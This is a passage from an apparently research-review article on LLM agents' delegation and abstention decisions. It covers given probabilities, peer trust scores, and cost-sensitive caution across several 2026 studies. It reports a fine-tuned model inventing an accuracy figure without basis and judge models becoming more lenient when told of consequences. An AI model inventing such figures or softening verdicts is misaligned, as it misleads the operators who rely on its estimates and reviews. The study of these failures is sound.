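The prompt also states that the partner has a separate hidden state for each domain, that these states are independent at the start, and that the software change affects only X. In real use, a model would have to discover this structure itself. A model that ignores the Y failure is correctly applying a rule it has just read. An orchestrator that sees an agent succeed in 9 of 10 coding tasks and 3 of 10 payments has no such rule, and would have to work out from other agents' records whether the two skills are correlated.

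A test of discovery would replace the statement about independence with those records. In one version, agents good at Y would also tend to be good at X, and in another the two skills would be unrelated. A failure at Y should lower the model's estimate for X only in the first version. A model that ignored Y in both versions would pass Chu and Huang's pair but miss useful evidence in the first.

### Giving models the exact probabilities

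Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios to separate bad estimates from bad choices. They added a message giving the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, calculated from the rules and the results so far. After a first success in the three-job example, the message would give a 50.75% chance that the partner is good in both domains, 21.75% that it is good only in X, 19.25% only in Y and 8.25% in neither. The message would not recommend an action.

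The table compares decisions that followed the same history, where the model gave a valid answer both times.

| Model | Scenarios with all three right, before and after (of 24) | Errors repaired | New errors | Decisions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24, 23 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20, 20 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20, 22 | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18, 19 | 4 | 3 | 59 |
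| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16, 18 | 2 | 0 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16, 17 | 6 | 5 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 12, 20 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

With the probabilities, the agents corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones across 396 decisions. Most of Qwen's large gain came from producing readable answers rather than from better judgment. Of its eight improvements after identical histories, six replaced an unreadable answer with a correct one.

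Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once under each condition, so some of these repairs and new errors, including Haiku's five, may be due to random variation in the models' answers.

Supplying probabilities helped much more in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, by Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026). In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize, and the model can either open boxes to check, which incurs a penalty, or commit to one. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities for each box and in 94% with them. When the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 11% and 20%.

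The two results are compatible because the model in the box task had no other way to learn the probabilities, whereas Chu and Huang's models could already calculate them from the prompt. Giving a model probabilities helps most when it lacks them and has room to reason about them. In more realistic tasks, where Ding and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities, the gains were small. Average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 for answering questions with optional search, and from 0.229 to 0.240 for reading data files.

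### What happens when agents receive trust scores

A platform that publishes a partner's success rate by skill might help an orchestrator, because the orchestrator could not work out that rate for itself. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models that could hand parts of a task to one another. In some conditions, the orchestrator could look up a card with each peer's record on seven skills. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, showed 27 successes in 34 numerical tasks but 12 in 22 tasks with long inputs.

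Without any information about peers, the orchestrator sent 14.2% of delegations to the peer with the best record for the skill. This rose to 29.5% when it could look up peers' cards as it worked, but fell to 20.8% when the prompt also described every peer from the start, using the same records. An orchestrator may therefore make better use of a score if it looks it up when choosing a peer.

The quality of the finished work did not detectably change in any condition. One likely reason is that the models seldom delegated, so choosing a better delegate had few chances to affect the result. Without peer information, they delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. Even with the cards, about 70% of delegations went to a peer without the best record. Some of those choices may have been harmless, since a few successes can decide which of two similar peers has the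 best record.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) also reports that agents' memory of their peers changed whom they consulted, with no detected gain in accuracy. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), whose title states its main conclusion, compares negotiating agents that receive only trust scores with agents that also receive instructions on using them in proposals and votes.

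Trust scores can still be useful, but these results show that an operator should measure the decisions and outcomes that follow from a score as well as its accuracy. An orchestrator that knows the success rate for payments is 30% still doesn't know what a failed payment would cost.

### Whether caution rises with the stakes

The stakes differ between Chu and Huang's scenarios, and a model that ignored them could hardly match Sol's results. But the tasks and the partner's behaviour vary too, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the stakes. Other studies from 2026 directly change how serious an error is. In most of them, the model decides whether to rely on its own answer, not on a partner's.

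More caution need not mean more checking, as the earlier example of a reviewer who misses errors showed. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally for an agent deciding whether to act on an old memory, such as a customer's address. As the loss from an error grows, the best choice can change from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check. Their program for applying this result spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. The program compares the options by formula, so its success does not show how well a language model would make the choice itself.

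When models must weigh their own confidence against the penalty for a wrong answer, many respond only weakly to the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost every question, even on a very hard exam.

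*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests a decision closer to delegation. Models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a human. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. When the prompt mentioned no costs, GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once that accuracy exceeded 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B would have passed most cases to a human even at 100%.

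The researchers then added a sentence saying that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking the human, so a model should act only when the action is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model's choice was consistent with that threshold.

| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning, no costs | More reasoning and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
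| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

A model that is not given the costs cannot work out the threshold, so its score in the columns without costs is not a failure. The useful comparison is between the columns with costs, where more reasoning considerably improved both models' choices. The table covers only one cost ratio, so it shows that stating the costs can help but not how caution changes as the costs rise.

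DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases, including in a domain it had not been trained on. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model generated one without any basis, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An orchestrator with the same training might invent a success rate for a partner with no track record.

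The wording of the prompt can also make models more cautious. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models under a rule that rewarded them for declining to answer when unsure. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

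Moon then told the models how likely a given answer was to be right. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would still have scored higher by declining every question.

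High stakes can even make a model less strict. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that language models judging other models' answers became about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more lenient, on average, when the prompt described the consequences of their verdicts. Those consequences fell on the model being judged, whereas an orchestrator that accepts bad work bears the loss itself. An orchestrator reviewing its partner's code could face both kinds of consequences if rejecting the code would lead to the partner's replacement.

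These studies don't show that LLM agents generally become more cautious as the stakes rise. Small models often ignore a stated cost, explicit reasoning helps, and Sol handles stated costs almost perfectly. Unlike the 12-case test described earlier, none of the studies keeps a partner's record fixed while changing only the consequences of its failure.

An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hard exam at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where declining everything scores zero. The score stayed negative because the model was overconfident. The results also depend on which questions the operator uses to calibrate that confidence. When Moon calibrated models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the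 adjustment to another, a 75% threshold gave worse results than simply telling the models they could abstain.

An outside rule needs a figure for the loss, as the models in these tests did. An operator might know the amount of an invoice but not the loss from a damaged relationship with the supplier. Even Sol had every such figure in its prompt when it achieved its near-perfect score.
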